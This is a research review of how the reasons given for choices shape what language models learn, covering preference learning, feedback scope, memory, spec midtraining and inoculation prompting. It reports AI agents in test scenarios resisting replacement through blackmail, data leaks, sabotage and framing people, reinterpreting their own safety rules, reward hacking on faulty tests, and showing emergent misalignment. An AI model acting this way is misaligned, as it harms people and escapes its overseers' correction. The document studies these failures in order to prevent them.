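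The equality version still scored 0.78 on picking up the cube when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Replacing a single wording with 16 paraphrases raised its score from 0.82 to 0.87, even though some paraphrases mentioned the misleading colour, as in "red cube is larger".

However, a program rather than a person gave all of these reasons. In the cube tests, it gave "the cube is larger" as the reason for every choice, and that was always the real reason. In the other tests, it sampled a reason from the components of the score that decided the choice, favouring those that contributed most. The experiments therefore measure what a learner can gain from reasons that are true by construction. The choice blindness experiments found that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. If the equality version were trained on a false reason, training would push the model to ignore whatever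 had really caused the choice.

Telling people in advance what to compare could make the strict assumption more accurate. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot identify features that its earlier lessons left unclear, such as how far to keep a cup of coffee from a person. The robot then showed people pairs of movements that differed on those features and asked them to focus on the differences when choosing. It interpreted their choices as if no other feature had any influence. In a user study, the choice of pairs and the instruction each improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted. Nobody had to work out afterwards which difference had mattered, but the robot needed a list of possible features from the start.

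### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also write its own reasons before it judges. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to list the differences between two answers, mark each one as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and then pick the better answer. The experiments test whether correct verdicts are evidence of correct reasons, but not how far a criterion should extend, because the models write new criteria for every pair.

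Chen and colleagues first trained a model on examples of such judgments, then trained it further in different ways. They compared its reasons with reference reasons, which another language model had reconstructed from comparisons where human annotators agreed. When the further training rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on these comparisons rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of reference reasons the model found fell from 68% to 54%. Correct verdicts with unsupported reasons became twice as common. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that penalizes models swayed by style, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

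When training gave credit for a correct verdict only to the extent that the model's reasons also matched the reference reasons, the model found 80% of those reasons, its accuracy on the first set reached 77.7%, and its RM-Bench accuracy rose to 76.1%. Accuracy on familiar comparisons can hold steady while a model's reasons get worse, so a developer who plans to apply those reasons to new cases needs to check them directly.

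### Letting people correct the inference

ReCouPLe draws its own inferences from a person's stated reasons, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues show people a preference model's inferences and let them edit those they disagree with. Their system prompts a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions. These include emotional depth, action intensity and humour for films, and privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas.

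In two preregistered experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 people chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, a second group saw three inferences about themselves, such as that they liked emotional depth, and kept or removed each one. A third group could set each inference to one of five levels, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the model's accuracy at predicting a choice it had not trained on.

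| What people did | Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose only | Model using the ten dimensions, against one using ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Kept or removed inferences | Ten dimensions with edits, against the same dimensions without | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changed the level of inferences | Ten dimensions with edits, against the same dimensions without | +2.3 | +2.6 |

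The largest gains came from restricting the model to differences that someone might plausibly cite, which required no feedback from the person. This supports the idea that ordinary preference models lose accuracy by giving weight to every difference. The edits added a smaller gain in three of the four comparisons, and their advantage shrank as the model saw more choices.

In the film condition where people edited by keeping and removing, their edits did not improve accuracy, but they clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included the edits. They also rated the predictions of the model with their edits more highly. People may like a description because they helped write it. A developer who measured success by asking users whether their profile looked right would have counted the edits as an improvement.

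The kind of edit may also matter. If people can only keep or remove inferences, someone who picks an action film for its story can remove the inference that they like action, but can't say that they chose the film despite the action, as they could with five levels. This would explain the results for films but not those for moral dilemmas, where keeping and removing brought the larger gain.

The method turns remarks about single choices into a general preference by averaging. If "you like emotional depth" appears after four choices and the person keeps it twice, the estimate is half what it would be if they had kept it every time. One remark therefore can't dominate the estimate once a dimension has come up often. But a mild liking for emotional depth in every film can produce the same average as a strong liking in dramas and none in comedies. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept each person within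 one domain, so they didn't test whether a person's taste in films predicts their taste in books.

### Feedback with a condition attached

Some remarks state part of their scope. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". The easiest way to use this sentence is to add it to the prompt of every later conversation, but the model may then drop emojis from messages to friends as well. Their alternative, C3PO, trains the model on cases that mark out where the feedback applies:

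1. GPT-4 lists categories of request to which the feedback could apply and writes requests inside its scope. If the feedback asks for code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions, one such request is to write a basic queue in Python.
2. GPT-4 writes requests near the scope, which resemble the first kind but should get the usual treatment. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
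3. The system takes requests well outside the scope from an existing dataset, such as when the Haitian revolution began.
4. The original model answers all these requests, then revises only the answers inside the scope to follow the feedback.

The training loss has a part for each group of requests:

L = L_DPO(inside) + λ₁ L_SFT(outside) + λ₂ L_SFT(near)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here it makes the revised answer more likely relative to the original one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes given answers more likely. Here it uses the original model's own answers, which discourages changes outside the feedback's scope. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the two SFT parts.

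Stephan and colleagues tested the method on a small open model, Mistral 7B, with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. They measured how much more closely the model followed the feedback inside its scope, and how much its behaviour changed near and outside that scope. The combined score averages the first measure with one minus the second.

| Method | Compliance inside the scope | Change elsewhere | Combined |
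|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, and the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SFT on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| SFT on revised answers and on unchanged answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO inside the scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Asking the model to reason first halved the unwanted changes but reduced compliance so much that the combined score hardly moved. C3PO lost much less compliance. Compared with the prompt alone, it reduced compliance by about 0.11 and changes outside the feedback's scope by about 0.35. On these figures, the prompt would be the better choice only if failing to follow feedback where it applies were more than about three times as bad as following it where it doesn't. Compliance inside the scope fell substantially when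 Stephan and colleagues restrained the model more, by making it match the original's full range of probable answers outside the scope and not just its sampled answers.

C3PO learns the scope that GPT-4 assigns to the feedback. GPT-4 also wrote half of the feedback and judged most of the results, so the experiment couldn't detect cases where a user meant something different. For example, someone who finds emojis unprofessional in emails to their boss would probably dislike them in emails to clients too. But GPT-4 could easily generate a request for a client email as an example just outside the scope, and training would then teach the model to keep the emojis there. Showing the user a few of these out-of-scope requests before training would catch some of these errors.

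A later method, described in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), postpones the decision until more feedback arrives. If a user rejects a film and says "I wanted something from the 90s", for example, the system provisionally adds that requirement to the ones it has already accepted. It then suggests several films that meet them all, and accepts the new requirement only if nothing the user says contradicts the set. Otherwise it drops it and tries another.

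In a film recommendation task, this method ended with a suitable film 73% of the time when it could make 20 suggestions, and 86% of the time with 60. The best prompting-based method reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback. Li and colleagues also calculate how much it helps when users name what is wrong. Suppose there are H possible requirements, the user has K of them, and an informative remark leads the system to a missing one with probability p. The number of proposals to test grows roughly in proportion to H if users don't name what is wrong, and to K/p if they do. For 200 possible requirements, 4 real ones and p = 0.5, those values are 200 and 8, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

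This caution depends on users objecting to wrong suggestions, because the system counts a lack of objection as support. The method also assumes that the user's requirements stay fixed throughout the search. It can establish that the user wants a film from the 1990s tonight, but not that they will want one next week.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong situation

Many assistants now store what users tell them and add it to later prompts. This resembles the prompt-only method that Stephan and colleagues found prone to over-generalization. Models have improved since 2024, but they still over-generalize in tests from 2026.

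The most direct test keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built 1,227 such pairs of situations from 45 preferences. In one pair, the user's stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee, and they ask what to buy at a market stall. In the first situation, they have plenty of credit on their wristband. In the second, they have only enough for the self-serve urn. The preference should guide the first answer but not the second.

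When Claude Opus 5 chose among four prepared replies, it recommended the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the house drip in the second. When it had to write the reply itself, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop, which still followed the preference.

This was typical. In their written answers, the eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, but got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. When they chose among prepared replies, they got both right in 24% to 66%. The two tasks had different scoring rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. But even on pairs where a model chose the right reply both times, it used the preference in both written answers at least 72% of the time.

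GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another language model judged the answers, so some of the failures may be disputable. But on a revised sample of 200 pairs, two people agreed about where the preference applied in 99% of their judgments. The results also leave out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if they have company. Between 6% and 18% of pairs were excluded for this reason or because an output was invalid.

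Checking whether a preference is relevant to the topic doesn't solve the problem. A classifier shown only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A taste in coffee is relevant to every question about what coffee to order, including those where it shouldn't decide the answer. A stricter instruction that a preference can be true without applying helped somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers 54% of the time, down from 71%, and got both right 27% of the time, up from 18%. But when models chose among prepared replies, seven of the eight also used the preference less often where it did apply.

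Other tests found the same pattern. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested ten models on tasks such as applying to a bank officer for a loan, where some of a user's usual preferences would be out of place. No model applied the appropriate preferences often and the inappropriate ones rarely, and a Qwen3 reasoning model applied the inappropriate ones slightly more often.

*OP-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without memory systems. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%, and systems that built detailed profiles of the user tended to do worse than those that only retrieved old messages. The scores also penalize needless repetition and excessive agreement with the user, so the drop overstates the effect of mistakes about scope.

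### Why models apply preferences they know don't fit

Models often recognize that a preference doesn't apply and use it anyway, as the earlier results for Gemma-4-31B-it showed. Jang and colleagues looked for the point at which this goes wrong. They had models label each stored preference "apply" or "suppress", and read off a score from the probabilities of the two labels:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

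They then added an instruction to write a reply afterwards, and measured the score before the model had written any of the reply. The instruction alone moved the scores towards "apply" for all four models. For Gemma on *BenchPreS*, the average shift was about 5.2, enough to move a score of −3 (a 5% chance of applying the preference) to 2.2 (a 90% chance). Asking for a fixed phrase instead of a reply caused little or no shift in that direction.

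Scores rose both for preferences that fitted and for those that didn't. Those that fitted still tended to score higher, and the models' ability to tell the two kinds apart barely changed. In terms of the earlier calculation, the models behaved as if the probability at which a preference is worth applying had dropped.

If so, the fix is to make the decision separately. Jang and colleagues had Gemma label the preferences in one call, then gave it those labels in a second call to write the reply. Use of inappropriate preferences on *BenchPreS* fell from 9.44 to 1.06 out of 10, while the score for following appropriate ones stayed at 8.2. On another benchmark, inappropriate use fell only from 8.30 to 5.23, where the model's labels were less accurate and the second call couldn't correct them.

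Evidence from real conversations fits this account. In *RealCompanion* (2026), presenting earlier messages to a model as "retrieved memories" raised its use of them from 51% to 61% when it needed no memory, and from 49% to 63% when it did. This made only a small difference to how well the model distinguished the two cases.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers another explanation, attraction bias, which is the tendency of models to reuse words and styles that appear in their context. In one example, the stored preference is that the user enjoys a lively home full of people, and the user asks about buying something for a moody cat. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the memory, but became much more likely with it. Attraction bias may well contribute once the model is writing. It doesn't easily explain the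 shift that Jang and colleagues measured, because that shift appeared before the reply began and the same preferences were present with or without the instruction.

### Preferences that should carry over

Making assistants more reluctant to use preferences has a drawback, because some preferences should extend to requests the user never mentioned. Guo and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of cruelty-free cosmetics and eco-friendly cleaning supplies, tested this kind of extension with 100 invented users. Each user had ten preferences that emerged in conversation and three more that could be inferred from those ten through a shared underlying reason. In the test of the inferred preferences, users revealed even the original ten only indirectly, by describing their experiences over several conversations.

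The models did worse on the inferred preferences than on the original ones, but a reminder to review past preferences helped. With the reminder, five of the seven models scored higher on the inferred preferences than they had on the original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below their original scores. For the other five, much of the problem was apparently that they weren't consulting the user's preferences at all. The GPT-5 models already consulted them more often, so more of their difficulty was in working out what the reason implied.

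These scores are imperfect evidence about scope because a language model decided which further preferences followed from the original ones. A real person who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may not care whether their kitchen cleaner is cruelty-free. The test also rewarded models for using preferences and included no requests where they should have ignored them. The reminder that helped on this test might well have worsened results in *PairPref*, and the stricter instruction from *PairPref* might have lowered these scores.

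A stated reason could help with both errors. Someone who avoids milk because they dislike the taste might make an exception for a friend's birthday cake, but someone with a milk allergy can't. The person with the allergy also has to avoid butter and cream sauces, which the other person may enjoy. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues kept a preference fixed while changing the reason for it, so their results don't show whether models would treat these two people differently.

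## Experiments on training language models with the reasons behind behaviour

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the reason for a preference changes how a language model generalizes it. They taught two models the same cheese preferences with different reasons, then checked what else each model preferred.

### Identical preferences with different reasons

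A *model spec* is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs covering the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by a liking for affordable, accessible things, and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They call this stage *model spec midtraining* because it comes between the initial training on general text and the later fine-tuning on conversations. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

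The model trained on documents about affordability also preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. Training on documents about American culture led the other model to take more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues trained models on the documents but replaced the cheese conversations with general instruction data. These models generalized less well to the value in their documents, so the cheese conversations contributed to the effect even though they concerned only cheese.

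The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, much as the ibuprofen comparison is consistent with four scopes, and the reasons supplied beforehand determined which value each model learned. But neither model had to infer how far its reason extended. The documents already presented affordability as a general value, whereas someone who prefers cream cheese "because it's cheaper" may care about price only when buying groceries. In experiments of this kind, developers or their models usually write the reasons to cover many cases, so the reasons are more like Lord Atkin's sentence about manufacturers than a comment explaining one judgment.

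### Agents tempted to do harm

Li and colleagues also tested whether explanations could prevent serious misbehaviour. In their test scenarios, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, without the tools or long email threads used in the test.

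Training on documents that explained the principles, followed by fine-tuning, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. The conversations used for this baseline already included reasons, because the assistant reasoned in writing before it answered. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of explaining the principles in advance, but not how a model trained on reasons differs from one trained on none.

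The benefit also depended on how much fine-tuning data the model received. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of harmful actions, though this doesn't count the documents themselves as training data. On Qwen3-32B, the baseline with written reasoning caught up when it had the most data. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

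### Bare rules and explained rules

A developer writing a longer spec could use the extra length to explain the rules or to add more of them. Li and colleagues compared these options by testing three specs that shared five core rules. The first stated only the rules and what they required. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers used the same number of training tokens for all three.

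Both longer specs reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is an error about what a rule is for, so it makes sense that explanations helped more than subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, so length can't account for the difference between them. But subrules helped too, so some of the improvement over bare rules may come from any added detail about what the rules mean. A developer who can list the important cases may not need to explain much, but explanations should matter more in cases nobody listed.

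### Showing the right action and explaining it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the effect of including reasons in the training examples themselves. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a very similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

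The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the new transcripts also resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misaligned actions to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

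Another dataset contained just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model trained on this advice performed as well as one trained on about 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

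To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to more closely follow Anthropic's constitution, the document describing Claude's intended character. The trained model took misaligned actions 1% of the time with this rewriting and 19% without it. Removing an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, made almost no difference.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparisons changed several things at once. Rewriting a response, or telling the assistant to be careful and transparent, can improve the advice and its tone as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would remove only the explanation from each response and keep its decision and general quality the same. The fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence for training on carefully reasoned responses, but weaker evidence that the reasons caused the improvement.

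More varied data can help even when nobody adds reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues modified conversations used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses. They added descriptions of tools the model never needed and used more varied system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. The users' requests stayed the same, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the tests. The researchers also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI characters. The stories included the characters' reasons, but the researchers aren't sure this was necessary, since any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

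### An independent test of training on documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a fictional world to test how robust these effects are. A model assigns crews to trading voyages, and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that ignores cost. For example, the charter favours qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. The researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

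When the approaches later led to different choices, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. This supports the cheese result in a new setting and with a much larger model. But the effect was easy to reverse. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter, and its answers still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

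Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign of brittleness, which it clearly is for a developer who wants a model to keep its principles. The change is more reasonable for a learner trying to understand a person. The other 8,028 examples contained no information about what to do when profit and the charter conflict, so the model could learn this only from the 164. Someone who says they care about fairness but always picks the cheaper crew gives the learner evidence about how much weight they put on fairness. Similarly, the model kept following the charter as the cost of doing so rose before it saw the conflicting examples, but afterwards it followed the charter less often as the cost rose.

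A second experiment tested clauses missing from the fine-tuning examples, which showed only five of the charter's seven. Models learned those five completely with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. The dispatchers in these documents aimed to apply the charter exactly, so the test is probably closer to Li and colleagues' bare rules than to their explained ones.

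The kind of later training also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but in Baines and colleagues' experiment the documents made much less difference after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined documents about how AI systems behave, and according to Baines and colleagues, the documents' effects tended to disappear when the models later learned to reason. Baines and colleagues based most of their results on one training run and used publicly known methods, so AI companies may get better results with unpublished ones.

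### A purpose that keeps behaviour from spreading

In the experiments described so far, reasons helped models extend good behaviour to new cases. A reason can also limit how far a model extends bad behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asked for code and the assistant gave insecure code without a warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

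One of their control datasets had the same insecure code, but the users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) restate the original explanation that the stated purpose accounts for the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions. A helpful assistant that writes flawed code for a teacher has no reason to behave badly elsewhere, but a model trained on insecure code with no stated purpose may infer that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant would also do things like praise Nazis.

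This experiment isolates the effect of reasons particularly well because the assistant's replies were identical in both datasets. It also shows that a reason can affect cases it doesn't mention, since none of the users explained how the assistant should answer questions about history or medicine.

But when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the stated purpose did not remove the problem completely. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the dataset with the legitimate purposes and asked it questions unrelated to code. Its answers were almost never misaligned. When the researchers added that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. In one example, the user asked for the model's thoughts on gender roles, and it replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code answered normally when given the same wording, so the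 wording alone wasn't responsible.

The lesson was meant to apply only to requests for insecure code, but GPT-4.1 seems to have applied it based partly on whether a prompt resembled the training prompts. A test that used only ordinary questions would have missed this. The effect varied between models, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the added wording.

### Inoculation prompting

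Developers can deliberately add an explanation of this kind through *inoculation prompting*. They insert an instruction into the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with Spanish answers written in capital letters. A model trained on these answers without an added instruction learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction accounted for the Spanish, so fitting the examples required less change to the model's general behaviour.

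The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples of insecure code kept the model from becoming broadly misaligned, although it still wrote insecure code. The instruction had to be relevant. One saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error worked, but a similarly worded one saying only that users often ask for code did not.

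Tan and colleagues also tested whether an explanation's effect depends on what the model already knows. They first taught a model that one character, Alice, speaks German and another, Bob, speaks Spanish, then trained it on more German answers. When the instruction during this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German as Bob too, but when it was "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice" had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned about Alice beforehand. As in explanation-based learning, the model needed the right background knowledge to limit the scope of the examples.

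Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a spurious feature. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Adding an instruction that reviews about ambiance score higher prevented most of the resulting loss of accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. The true statement about ambiance seems to have kept the model from treating the pattern as a general fact about reviews.

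Small changes in wording can have large effects. In an experiment on stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better if they brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, in practice, instructions to behave badly often fail to produce bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The developer must also know before training begins which behaviour to exclude.

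An inoculation prompt differs from a person's stated reason because it doesn't need to be true or sincere. The people who wrote the insecure code, for example, may not have been malicious. The prompt only has to make the examples unsurprising, whereas a learner uses an annotator's reason to infer what the annotator thinks about other cases. The experiments are still relevant because they show that adding one sentence can change what a model learns from otherwise identical examples.

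### When the limits fail

Models can also learn to show the unwanted behaviour when the inoculation prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to personal questions that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without it identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting from the training examples. Most models trained with it almost never did so without a system prompt at test time. But with the inoculation prompt back in place, the models identified as Hitler almost every time.

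Some models also did this after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. A learner that understood the original as an explanation wouldn't make this mistake, so these models seem to have relied partly on its wording. But with a different inoculation prompt, the Hitler persona reappeared only when the test instruction was very similar to the one used in training.

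*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive suppressed behaviour most strongly when the model represents them internally much as it represents the original instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented marker for unsafe behaviour and found that the behaviour often returned even when a prompt negated the marker.

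Including reasoning in the training answers may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented the wrong answers as a game. When they tested it with the same instruction on unrelated questions, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 3.1% when another model had reasoned before writing the training answers and the reasoning stayed in the data. It was 6.3% when they used answers produced in the same way but deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement came from other differences in the data.

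### The same statement in prompts and in documents

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared the two main ways of supplying a reason. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests, which taught it to *reward hack*, meaning to get a high score without doing the task properly. This made the model misaligned in other situations. When the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated on the coding problems but did not become broadly misaligned.

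In another version, Jose and Stastny left the prompts unchanged and first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. As in Baines and colleagues' experiment, a model's statements about a principle poorly predicted how it would apply that principle.

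Documents did work when they taught a new association. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. They suggest that documents can create a connection more easily than override an existing one, such as that between cheating and bad character. This would help explain why the cheese documents succeeded, since a model probably has few firm beliefs about what cream cheese implies about art. But the experiments also used different models and training methods, so other explanations are possible.

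The evidence that prompts work better is also mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, but Jose and Stastny cite an outside replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. If Jose and Stastny are right about existing associations, a developer should be especially careful with reasons that conflict with common opinion, such as liking a film because it is predictable. In their experiment, a statement that failed in documents succeeded when it accompanied every training example. A developer can present an annotator's reason in the same way, by attaching it to the judgment it explains.
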